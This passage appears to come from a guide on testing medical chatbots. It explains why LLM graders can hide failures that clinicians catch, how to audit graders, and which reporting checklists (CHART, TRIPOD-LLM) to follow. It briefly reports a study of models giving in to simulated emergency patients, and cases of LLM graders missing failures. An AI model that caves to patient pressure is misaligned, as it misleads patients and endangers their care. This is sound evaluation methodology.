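High overall agreement with clinicians isn't enough either. Suppose that, in the invented test above, a grader wrongly passes 10 of the assistant's 40 failures and wrongly fails 5 of the clinicians' 75 successes. It agrees with the human scorers on 185 of 200 transcripts, or 92.5%, but it gives both groups a score of 70, which removes the 15-point gap between them.

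Real graders have blind spots of this kind. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to simulated emergency patients. On that question, a panel of three LLM graders agreed almost perfectly with two physicians. But one physician thought the model had avoided the issue in 5.3% of the 95 conversations, and the other thought so in 10.5%, while the panel never chose that label. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), by contrast, the graders were nearly a point stricter than clinicians on clinical safety, though slightly more lenient on whether the task got done.

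To check a grader, clinicians should score a random sample of transcripts from each group on the same sheet, without seeing the grader's marks. The practice then counts the grader's wrong passes and wrong fails separately for each behaviour and each group. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* shows how to keep the clinicians' ratings reliable. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced it, and the researchers checked the clinicians' agreement after every 30 conversations.

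If the grader does badly, clearer instructions may help. *Artificial Authority* describes a grader whose average error fell from 1.20 to 0.62 on a scale of 0 to 3 after researchers gave it examples and scoring guidelines. That is still a large error on such a short scale. Clinicians should keep scoring the emergency cases themselves, because there are few of them and a wrong pass there does the most harm.

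### What to record

Two reporting guidelines list the information readers need to interpret or repeat a test. CHART, published as *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), covers studies that put health questions to chatbots and assess the replies. TRIPOD-LLM, published as *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), covers medical research on LLMs more broadly.

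| | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, and date of release or last update | Name, version and last date of training |
| Prompts | Full text, sources and who wrote them | How researchers designed and chose them, and settings such as temperature |
| Use | Route of access, date, city, and whether each prompt had a separate chat | Date of use for closed models |
| Scoring | All replies, the standard for success, and whether assessors were blind | Assessors' qualifications and agreement, and how automated scores relate to human ones |
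| Setting | Target audience and comparator | Intended users and amount of human oversight |

These details matter because a company can change the model behind a chatbot without changing its name, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* notes. Prompts matter just as much. In the test by Hua and colleagues, one short instruction stopped models from giving advice before asking questions. If a report omits the instructions, a buyer can't tell which behaviour to expect.

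Neither checklist has a separate item for search settings. CHART counts retrieval as a way of tuning a model and requires a description of the data and parameters. For a retrieval-based assistant, the practice should record whether search was on, which sites or documents it covered, how many passages it returned and whether the assistant had access to health records or earlier chats. It should also save the passages, because web pages change and a saved copy makes it possible to check whether a wrong answer came from the page or from the model.

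Researchers often leave out details of how they tested a chatbot. The CHART team found 137 chatbot studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release, and fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date or the number of chats. Conversational studies seem no better. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies, and none gave its prompts in full.

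A complete report can still describe a bad test, and CHART's developers say it is not a tool for judging quality. CHART also doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. For trials, researchers can use CONSORT-AI, a checklist for AI trials, and add the model details from TRIPOD-LLM, because *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that CONSORT-AI doesn't include all of them.

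After approval, the practice can also use the record to rerun the LLM patients with the same prompts and settings when the company updates the model. If the assistant starts missing the detail about the stairs, the practice can bring back human testers.
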